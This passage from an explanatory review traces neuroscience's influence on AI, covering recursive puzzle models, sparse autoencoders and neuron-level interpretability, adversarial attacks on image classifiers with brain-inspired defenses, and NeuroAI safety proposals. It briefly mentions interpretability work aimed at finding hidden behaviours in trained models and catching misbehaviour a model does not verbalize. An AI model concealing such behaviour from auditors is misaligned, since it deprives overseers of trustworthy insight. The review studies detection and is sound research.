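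Rodrigues and Kang then tested whether HRM's modules really act as planner and worker. On Sudoku, erasing the slow state just before the answer lowered the share of correct cells by 26 points, while erasing the fast state at any single step lowered it by less than one point. This fits the idea that the slow state holds the answer in progress. On mazes, however, the fast state held most of the unfinished path. Replacing it with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step on, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the final step. Neither module therefore has a fixed role across tasks. They concluded that having two states mainly benefits researchers, who can intervene on each separately.

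In November 2026 Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, showed that a model with one state could beat TRM if parts of that state changed at different speeds. Their model, STRM, has a state with 512 channels (numbers) for each cell of the puzzle. After each run of the network, every channel moves part of the way towards the new output:

new s = (1 − a) · s + a · output

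The rate a is fixed for each channel and ranges from 1 to 1/49. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the fastest channel reaches 1 immediately. The slowest reaches only 0.02 after one run and 0.35 after 21. The model reads its answer from the slower half of the channels.

With the same number of weights and the same computation as TRM, STRM solved 92.1% of Sudoku-Extreme at its best point in training, compared with 88.3% for TRM in the same experiments. It also scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. At the end of training, it solved 55.0% of the Sudokus without averaging, 81.9% with one averaging rate for all channels, and 91.2% with the full range of rates. Most of the gain comes from changing the state gradually, but having several speeds adds about 9 points. Glass and colleagues think the slow channels help by making it harder to memorise the training puzzles, over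 99% of which the model solved without averaging.

### An older engineering idea

These results support the use of several timescales, but they don't show that the idea had to come from the brain. Glass and colleagues traced their design to Clockwork RNNs and to leaky integrators, units that average their input over time. In *A Clockwork RNN*, Koutník, Greff and colleagues (2014) divided a recurrent network into modules that update every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on. They wanted networks to remember information over many steps, which ordinary recurrent networks do badly because the error signal fades as it travels back through earlier steps during training. Updating some modules less often also saved computation. They cited no neuroscience as a source. Their predecessors included Jürgen Schmidhuber's networks of 1991 and 1992, in which a higher level could run more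 slowly than the one below. *Gated Feedback Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) credits Salah El Hihi and Yoshua Bengio with showing in 1995 that recurrent networks learn long-range patterns more easily when their units form groups with different timescales.

Wang and colleagues cited Clockwork RNNs, but discussed them as an example of the multi-timescale structure that matters in the brain's memory. The first study they cited on timescales in the cortex appeared in 2014, more than 20 years after Schmidhuber's networks. The engineering work isn't completely separate from neuroscience, because the leaky integrator is also a standard simple model of a nerve cell. Still, an engineer who had never read about cortical timescales could have built HRM from published machine learning methods.

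The strongest remaining possibility is convergence, but supporting it would require evidence that slow areas of the cortex do the same job as the slow channels, and the comparison with mice does not provide it. Some researchers still think biology is a useful guide. *Mela* (2026) brings back a hierarchy based on neuroscience to try to make models like TRM work at larger scales.

### Small models and the frontier

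When TRM appeared, it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, beating Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model that scored 4.9%. But in Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison, xAI's Grok 4 was already ahead, at 16.0%. The best of the small models described here also scored 16.0%, but by December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), the best commercial model scored 37.6%, and a system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers scored 54%.

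The comparison is somewhat uneven because the small models start from random weights and learn only from ARC-style puzzles, whereas the large ones have trained on much other material. ARC Prize suspects that this material includes ARC puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour codes in its reasoning without being told them. Small recursive models have also been useful in larger systems. The winning entry in the 2025 competition, which scored 24% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, included components based on TRM.

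## Neuroscience methods for understanding neural networks

While HRM's developers looked to the brain for a design, other AI researchers have looked to neuroscience for ways to study existing networks. Training sets a network's weights automatically, so engineers can read every number in the finished network without knowing what most of them do. In *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared this problem with the one neuroscientists face in explaining behaviour from the firing of neurons. Research on this problem in neural networks is called interpretability. One of its best-known tools, the sparse autoencoder, goes back to a 1996 explanation of simple cells in the visual cortex.

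### Describing a picture with few units

By the 1990s neuroscientists knew that simple cells respond to edges at particular positions and angles, but not why a brain would have such cells. One proposal was that the cortex describes each scene with a few active cells out of a large number. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested this proposal on photographs. Their program approximates a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of filters:

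patch ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ

Each filter φ is a fixed pattern of light and dark, and each activity a is a number that changes from patch to patch. The program looks for filters and activities that minimise

E = Σ (patch − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ · Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term adds up the squared error over all the pixels, so the program can't reduce activity by reproducing the image badly. The second term penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Olshausen and Field tried several penalty functions S, including |a| and log(1 + a²), and got similar results. With log(1 + a²), two units with an activity of 1 each add a penalty of 0.69, or 1.39 together. One unit with an activity of 1.41 adds only 1.10, although the squared activity adds up to 2 in both cases. The accurate description with the lowest penalty therefore uses few units.

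They started with 192 random filters and trained them on about 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Most of the filters turned into short edges or bars, each with its own position, angle and scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. The formula contains nothing about edges, and not every compact code produces them. Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly didn't resemble the receptive fields of any known cells.

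The match with the cortex was good but not exact. The learned filters were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Olshausen and Field also had no explanation for cells that prefer one direction of movement, or for complex cells.

The 1997 paper *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* focused on codes with more units than the input has dimensions. Many combinations of units can then reproduce the same picture, and a penalty on activity selects one that uses only the units it needs. Codes of this kind later became the important case for language models.

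### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons in artificial networks respond to seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers). The researchers' preferred explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which works as long as few concepts are present at once.

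If that is right, researchers should be able to recover the concepts by sparse coding, with the network's activity in place of the photograph. A sparse autoencoder does this by copying a layer's activity x through a larger set of units called features, few of which may be active at a time:

copy of x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ
loss = |x − copy of x|² + λ · Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is its direction (the pattern of neuron activity that it adds to the copy), and b is a constant. The two terms are the same as in 1996, reconstruction error and a penalty on activity. The penalty includes |dᵢ|, the length of the direction, because the program could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

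A layer with two neurons is enough to show how this separates concepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Korean text produces the activity (3, 4) and an HTTP request produces (3, 0). The first neuron is at 3 both times, so it mixes the two concepts. Now take one feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another with the direction (1, 0), and compute their activities as

Korean feature = ReLU(1.25·x₂)
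HTTP feature = ReLU(x₁ − 0.75·x₂)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. For Korean text the features come out at 5 and 0, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4). For the HTTP request they come out at 0 and 3, which gives back (3, 0). A text that contains both produces (6, 4), and the features are then 5 and 3.

Two features that simply copied the two neurons would also reconstruct everything perfectly. But they would need 3 + 4 = 7 units of activity for Korean text instead of 5, so the penalty pushes training towards the directions that match the concepts. (It also pushes every activity slightly below its true value, which the example ignores.)

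Bricken and colleagues changed an important part of the older method, the way it finds the activities. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best activities for every patch, a process that a circuit of competing units could carry out. A sparse autoencoder computes the activities in one step, as in the example. The Anthropic researchers wanted a method that could handle 8 billion samples of activity. They also worried that a more powerful search might find features in the activity that the network itself could not read.

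"Towards Monosemanticity" split the activity of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, some responding to things as specific as Arabic script. The typical feature had a close counterpart in a second network trained from a different random start, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average word or word fragment, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers increased that feature's activity, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. They also found features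 related to deception and bias, but cautioned that a model can represent lying without lying. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million words and word fragments.

Anthropic's 2023 paper cites Olshausen and Field's 1997 article for the assumption that most things worth representing in the world are rare at any given moment. The 2024 paper traces dictionary learning, the general name for methods of this kind, to Olshausen and Field, but treats it as a tradition within machine learning. That is fair, because engineers had been developing such methods for signal processing for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the 1996 study first among the early work that gave researchers some confidence in the approach.

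So brain research guided sparse autoencoders indirectly. Olshausen and Field developed their method to explain earlier findings about simple cells, and Anthropic's researchers knew the method's history. The part they kept is the penalty on activity, which separates the features. AI researchers took from neuroscience a theory of why cells respond as they do, and the recordings provided the data for that theory to match.

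### Concept cells, lesions and comparisons

Interpretability researchers have borrowed other methods more directly. Neuroscientists measure a cell's tuning curve by varying one property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line, and plotting the response. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers did this for image-classifier units that seemed to detect curves, showing them artificial curves of different angles and curvatures. The researchers then set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and this circuit reproduced the main findings from the trained network. Neuroscientists cannot yet test an explanation of the cortex by rebuilding part of it.

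In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the temporal lobe to locate the source of their seizures. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Such neurons are now called concept cells. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found similar units in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, to the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Goh's team compared these units with concept cells, but concept cells had not guided CLIP's design, so the resemblance is at most convergence.

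The comparison also shows how little researchers can learn about a single cell in a person. Quiroga's group could show each patient only about a hundred pictures, and later estimated that such a cell probably responds to dozens of people and things. With CLIP, researchers can test every unit on millions of pictures and look for exceptions.

Ablation resembles the older study of brain damage, in which neurologists infer what a brain area does from what patients lose when it is damaged. The two methods have similar weaknesses. According to Mineault and colleagues, removing the units involved in an unwanted behaviour often fails to remove the behaviour, because networks represent the same thing in several places.

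Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, is a way to compare systems that have no units in common. Researchers show the same pictures to a person and a network, then make a table for each of how much the responses to every pair of pictures differ. If both respond similarly to a cat and a dog, and very differently to a cat and a car, the two tables will correlate. Researchers also use related measures to compare artificial networks with each other.

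A more recent borrowing is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the properties that scientists associate with this kind of access, such as the ability to report a thought or deliberately hold it in mind. They found a small set of internal representations with these properties, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. They took no position on whether the models experience anything. The theory made a modest contribution here by supplying properties to test for.

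### The microprocessor test

When these methods are used on brains, nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can tell how often the methods miss it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience analyses on a system that engineers understand completely. They used an accurate simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. They chose three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and studied it while each one started up.

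"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017) imitated lesion studies by removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checking whether each of three video games still started. For 1,565 transistors, removal had no effect on startup, and for 1,560 it stopped every game from starting. The other 385 mattered for some games and not for others. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specialized for that game. But transistors carry out small general operations, such as part of an addition, and a game fails if it needs one that is missing.

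Tuning curves were just as misleading. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them had a direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying signals did better, recovering the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Even so, Jonas and Kording's analyses did not come close to an electrical engineering student's understanding of the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic.

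The test was harsh in that starting a game uses most of the chip. Jonas and Kording noted that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also warned against generalising too freely from chips to brains. But the chip is smaller and simpler than a brain and has no noise, so it is unclear why the same analyses would work better on brains.

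Researchers can inspect an artificial network as completely as Jonas and Kording could inspect the chip, but they have no engineer's diagram to check their conclusions against. This makes it hard to validate the features that sparse autoencoders find. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, many of the resulting features scored about as interpretable on standard measures as features from trained models. A plausible label on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

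### Losing to simple baselines

Without a diagram to check a method against, researchers can test whether it helps with a practical task. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford published AxBench, which uses Google's Gemma 2 models to test how well different methods detect a concept in a text and push a model towards it. They scored detection by how often a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sparse autoencoders averaged about 0.70. A method that needs no training scored about 0.94. It takes the model's average activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

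The gap was larger for steering, where the scores ran from 0 to 2. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 0.89, while turning up an autoencoder feature scored about 0.17. Later that year Dana Arad and colleagues found that choosing features by their effect on the model's output, rather than by the texts that activate them, made steering two to three times as effective. That brought sparse autoencoders close to methods that learn from labelled examples, but not close to prompting.

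Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted directly to a network's activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on safety problems.

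These comparisons favour the baselines in one way, because a probe or a difference of averages works only for a concept that somebody has already thought of and collected examples for. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for finding things that nobody was looking for. Bricken and colleagues reported surprises such as separate features for different kinds of base64, a way of writing data as text. But many researchers had hoped for much more, a complete list of a network's parts.

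### Back to single neurons

Mineault and colleagues observe that neuroscience shifted during the 2010s from studying single neurons to studying populations, and that interpretability then made the same shift with sparse autoencoders. In 2026 part of the field returned to studying single neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are understandable as they are.

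Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each direction separately. By his estimate, about 90% of these directions have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks many neurons seem to mix unrelated things because their jobs grow by small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

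Cammarata also went back to the field's most famous example, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The same article quoted two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford regarded the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood. Cammarata says his percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak responses are included.

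The follow-up studies are more exact. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This task was fairly easy, though, because the comparison was with random text.

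A critic writing as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the first of these measurements on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The share of neurons needed was smaller in larger models, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number in use at any moment still rose. The largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if its neurons were clean, a large model would not be easy to follow if thousands of them acted at once.

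Most earlier studies had examined what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a research programme run by Anthropic, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 pushes the model towards the name "John" in two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

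That is narrower than Cammarata's claim, since a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and a different concept in another. But it bears on the earlier confusion, because the tuning curve, the first method interpretability took from visual neuroscience, describes only what a unit responds to. Jonas and Kording had shown on the chip that a unit's responses can be a poor guide to its function, and Arad's steering results suggest the same about autoencoder features.

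It is less clear that single neurons are more useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through extra training. Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team had shifted from decomposing whole networks towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

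### What networks allow that brains do not

An interpretability researcher can record every unit in a network without noise, repeat any input exactly, and replace the activity for one word with the activity for another to see what changes. Mineault and colleagues contrast this with brain research, where in 2024 nearly complete recordings of single neurons existed only for tiny animals, a worm and the zebrafish. The largest recordings in mice covered about a million neurons at once, and experimenters had limited ability to change the activity of a chosen circuit. Much of neuroscience's toolkit was built to cope with noisy and incomplete recordings, so it is of little use to someone who has all the data. Mineault and colleagues think AI researchers may already have adopted many of the ideas from neuroscience that are useful to them.

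Some researchers consider the transfer of methods from interpretability to neuroscience underexplored, but there are a few examples. Researchers who study networks often adjust an image step by step until it excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible, and Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used the same technique to make images that drive V4 neurons in monkeys. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to relate features in vision models to fMRI recordings, returning Olshausen and Field's idea to the study of the visual system, where it began.

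The most promising route may be the digital twin, a network trained to predict the activity of an animal's neurons so closely that researchers can experiment on the network instead of the animal. They can silence any unit in the twin and try thousands of images in an afternoon. But a twin can predict the recordings well and still work differently from the brain, so the results count as findings about the brain only after researchers have tested them in the animal.

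## Brain-like vision models and adversarial images

Some researchers have copied parts of the brain's visual system into image classifiers, hoping to make them harder to fool. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. Such images, called adversarial examples, are a safety problem because anyone who can alter an input a little may be able to choose what the system gets wrong. People recognise the altered photograph as easily as the original, so the brain's way of seeing seems to be more robust. If so, a network that works more like a brain should be more robust too.

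### How small changes add up

An attacker can use backpropagation to find out how the network's error L would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The simplest attack then changes every value in the image x by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the directions after each one.

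Suppose a network's preference for the right answer is a weighted sum of the image's values, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 (an invented figure). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker changes each value by 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, in whichever direction lowers the sum. Each change lowers it by only 0.00004, but the total is 150,528 × 0.01/255 = 5.9, which could easily reverse the decision. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel and the sum would typically move by about 0.015. This is why a network can cope with random noise and still fail under attack.

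Researchers score robustness in two main ways. Some fix a limit on the change, often 4/255 per value, and count how many attacked images the network still gets right. Others search for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. They may measure the size of a change by the largest difference in any one value, or by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The change in the example has an L2 norm of 1.5, less than the 1.7 produced by turning a single pixel from black to white.

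The standard defence, adversarial training, generates adversarial images against the network throughout training and teaches it to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Because adversarial training does not draw on brain research, it is a good baseline for judging methods that do.

### Learning from mice and monkeys

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, recorded thousands of neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at greyscale photographs. They used the recordings to estimate how similar the cortex's responses were to each pair of images. Then they trained a network to sort small pictures into ten categories, with an extra penalty if its own similarities differed from those of the mice. Slightly simplified, it minimised

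classification error + α · Σ (network similarity − mouse similarity)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

The network classified about 50% of pictures correctly under the heaviest random noise, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. The gain against attacks was much smaller. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the median change needed to fool the network rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034. When the researchers shuffled the mouse similarities, so that they no longer described how mice see, the median was still 0.0030. More than half of the gain therefore came from adding this kind of penalty and did not depend on the mouse data. Adversarial training reached a median of 0.029, more than eight times that of the mouse-trained network.

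Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) later questioned whether the rest of the gain depended on mouse data. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, they found that the mouse similarities correlated at 0.83 with a simple comparison of the images' pixels. They replaced the mouse data with a rule that treated two images as alike if their pixel similarity was above 0.8, as opposites if it was below −0.8, and as unrelated otherwise. Networks trained this way resisted random noise and two kinds of attack about as well as the mouse-trained ones. Neither kind of network resisted a third attack, SimBA, which makes small changes to an image and keeps those that lower the network's confidence. The mouse recordings led researchers to a useful penalty that also works without neural data.

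Some of the original team also looked for a simpler explanation of the gains. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023), they combined the coarse patterns of one photograph with the fine detail of another. The mouse-trained network was more likely than an ordinary one to classify these hybrid images by their coarse patterns. So were networks that other groups had made robust without brain data. Blurring images before classifying them also worked as a defence. This suggests that data from mice, which have much poorer eyesight than people or monkeys, had partly taught the network to ignore fine detail.

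The evidence from monkeys is somewhat better. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained a network to classify images while also predicting the responses of 458 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of two macaques. It did better than an ordinary network on 9 of 14 kinds of image corruption, such as noise and blur, though it had never trained on corrupted images. Shuffled recordings gave no benefit. In the 2023 study, which also tested this network against attacks, the average change needed to fool it rose from 1.9/255 to 2.6/255, and its preference for coarse patterns was weaker than the mouse-trained network's. So blurring explains less of the monkey result, but the gain is modest.

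### VOneNet

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) built a model of V1 into a network. They had compared 30 networks and found that those that better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in monkey V1 also classified more images correctly under weak adversarial attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

Their design, VOneNet, replaces the first layers of a convolutional network with a model of V1 that training does not change. The V1 model has 512 filters that respond to stripes. The researchers drew the filters' angles, sizes and stripe widths from distributions measured in monkeys. Half of the filters act like simple cells and half like complex cells. The model then adds random noise to every output, with more noise for more active units, because a real neuron's spike count also varies more when the neuron is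 more active. The remaining layers train normally.

The table compares VOneNet with three versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Network | Ordinary images | Under attack | Corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| With adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| With training on noisy and restyled images | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |
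| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training under attack and lost much less accuracy on ordinary images. But the attacks were weak. Those that limited the change to each pixel value allowed at most 1/255, whereas the adversarially trained network had trained on changes of up to 4/255. Dapello and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training was still the strongest defence against the kind of attack used in the training.

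They also removed parts of the V1 model one at a time. Without the noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, to about 4 points above the ordinary network. When they chose the filters' settings uniformly instead of copying the distributions found in monkeys, accuracy under attack did not fall. The noise therefore mattered far more than the exact match to monkey filters, and engineers had already used noise as a defence.

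Noise explained only part of VOneNet's gain. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total gain across attacks and corruptions, so the noise worked better combined with the V1-like filters. Noise can also make a network look robust by disrupting the attacker's calculations, without making the network's decisions more reliable. To reduce this problem, the researchers averaged ten estimates of the gradient at each step of an attack. When they switched the noise off during attacks, the network still kept more than half of its gain, so training with noise had evidently changed what the later layers learned.

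In another result, VOneNet predicted V1 about equally well with and without noise, but its robustness differed greatly. This weakens the argument that started the project, because it shows that a close match to V1 is not enough to make a network robust.

The monkey data may matter more for corrupted images. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) removed the noise from VOneNet and compared the two ways of choosing filters on a smaller set of images. Accuracy on corrupted images was 8.72% lower, in relative terms, with uniformly chosen settings than with the monkey settings. The difference was only about one percentage point in the 2020 experiments. Neither result shows that copying monkey filters protects a network from an attacker.

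### Beyond the first visual area

Object recognition depends on areas beyond V1. In 2023 Joel Dapello, Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues trained a network to match recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques while it learned to recognise objects. Networks that matched the recordings better made choices more like people's and were more robust to adversarial attack. The gains did not extend to categories of object missing from the recordings. This is a serious limit because such recordings are slow and expensive to collect, whereas adversarial training can use any labelled image.

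Harmonization, a method developed by Thomas Serre's group, uses human judgements instead of recordings. It penalises a network if the pixels that most affect its decision differ from the regions that people marked as useful in the ClickMe game. In a 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues reported that attacks on harmonized networks needed larger changes, and that the changes fell more on parts of the image that people use. People are more likely to notice such an attack. This is a different benefit from getting the right answer under attack, and it comes from research on behaviour. Adversarial training may offer some of the same benefit without human maps, since the network that best matched the ClickMe maps in the earlier comparison had been trained that way.

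### Attacking monkey neurons

All of these projects assumed that the brain resists small, well-chosen changes to an image. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested this at 21 recording sites in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex. Because they couldn't backpropagate through a brain, they trained a network to predict the sites' responses, designed attacks on the network, and showed the monkey the original and altered images. Each day they used the new responses to improve the network, and the attacks became stronger over six days.

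The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. The comparison was biased in the monkey's favour, because the researchers could attack the artificial units with full knowledge of the network but had only an approximate model of the brain.

The sites responded to image changes with an L2 norm of only 1, which people detected 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a change of 2.5 to a picture of a dog made it respond as strongly as it did to its preferred category. With a change of 10, images from the sites' least preferred categories drove them to about 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories.

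Monkeys might still recognize the dog. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) argued that the cortex probably represents an object by the activity of many neurons together, so one neuron can be easy to disturb while the animal still sees correctly. They assumed that the altered images had not fooled the monkey, but the experiment did not test this. Guo and colleagues had also suggested that the brain might correct such errors across many neurons, or in a later area. If it does, matching a network to individual neurons may not reproduce what makes vision robust.

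In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that images altered to fool several networks also pushed people towards the same mistakes when shown briefly. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, eight times the usual limit for testing networks. Guo and colleagues put the L2 norm of such a change at 48.7, and cited a finding that an attacker can fool people simply by pasting in another object when the norm is above about 20. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether people are vulnerable to the tiny changes that fool ordinary networks.

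### Robust networks that still see differently

If brain-like networks were naturally robust, we might also expect robust networks to resemble the brain. They do resemble V1, but *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to recordings from monkeys' V4 and inferotemporal cortex than ordinary networks were.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that adversarial training made networks much less similar to ordinary ones without making them more similar to the brain.

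*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026), a study of human judgements, points to the same conclusion. It used four of the best adversarially trained classifiers. The strongest classified 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 62.3% under a standard set of attacks limited to 4/255. The researchers used an image generator to search for images that these classifiers labelled differently, such as a picture that one classifier confidently called a lion and another a race car. They made 1,008 of these images, and 60 people chose between the two labels.

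Each classifier agreed with people's choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85 to 87% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because two classifiers disagreed about every picture and a person could agree with only one of them. But a classifier that drew its boundaries where people do would have agreed with them much more than half the time, and none did.

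A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be unusual, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday photographs.

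## Proposals to make AI safer by copying human motivation or brain data

Some researchers hope to copy much more from the brain than robust vision, including the motives that lead most people to care about others. They argue that people are the only known example of general intelligence, and that people can cooperate, explore safely and work out what others mean. If these abilities come from the brain's structure and the way it learns, neuroscientists may be able to explain them and engineers to copy them. Most of this work is still at the planning stage. The main exception is fine-tuning existing models, or training them further, on brain recordings.

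### The roadmap

In 2024 Mineault and colleagues collected seven proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer and assessed how useful and feasible each was. They took three goals from a DeepMind framework. Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs, specification means getting a system to do what people intend and not just what they literally asked for, and assurance means being able to check that it does. The table lists each proposal with a main obstacle to it.

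| Proposal | Obstacle |
| --- | --- |
| Build digital twins of sensory systems, find out what makes them robust and copy it | Too few recordings of neurons responding to adversarial images |
| Simulate whole animals, and eventually people, from recordings of brain activity and behaviour | Recordings in mammals cover only a small part of the brain |
| Simulate brains cell by cell from their wiring | Missing data on the wiring and on the properties of cells |
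| Build models of human thinking from parts that engineers can check separately | Researchers have specified people's built-in assumptions only in small demonstrations |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Many hours of good recordings needed from each person, while behaviour is cheaper to collect |
| Infer the goals that guide learning in the brain | Current tests cannot tell many candidate goals apart |
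| Use neuroscience methods to interpret networks | Many of the methods exist to cope with noise and missing data, which networks do not have |

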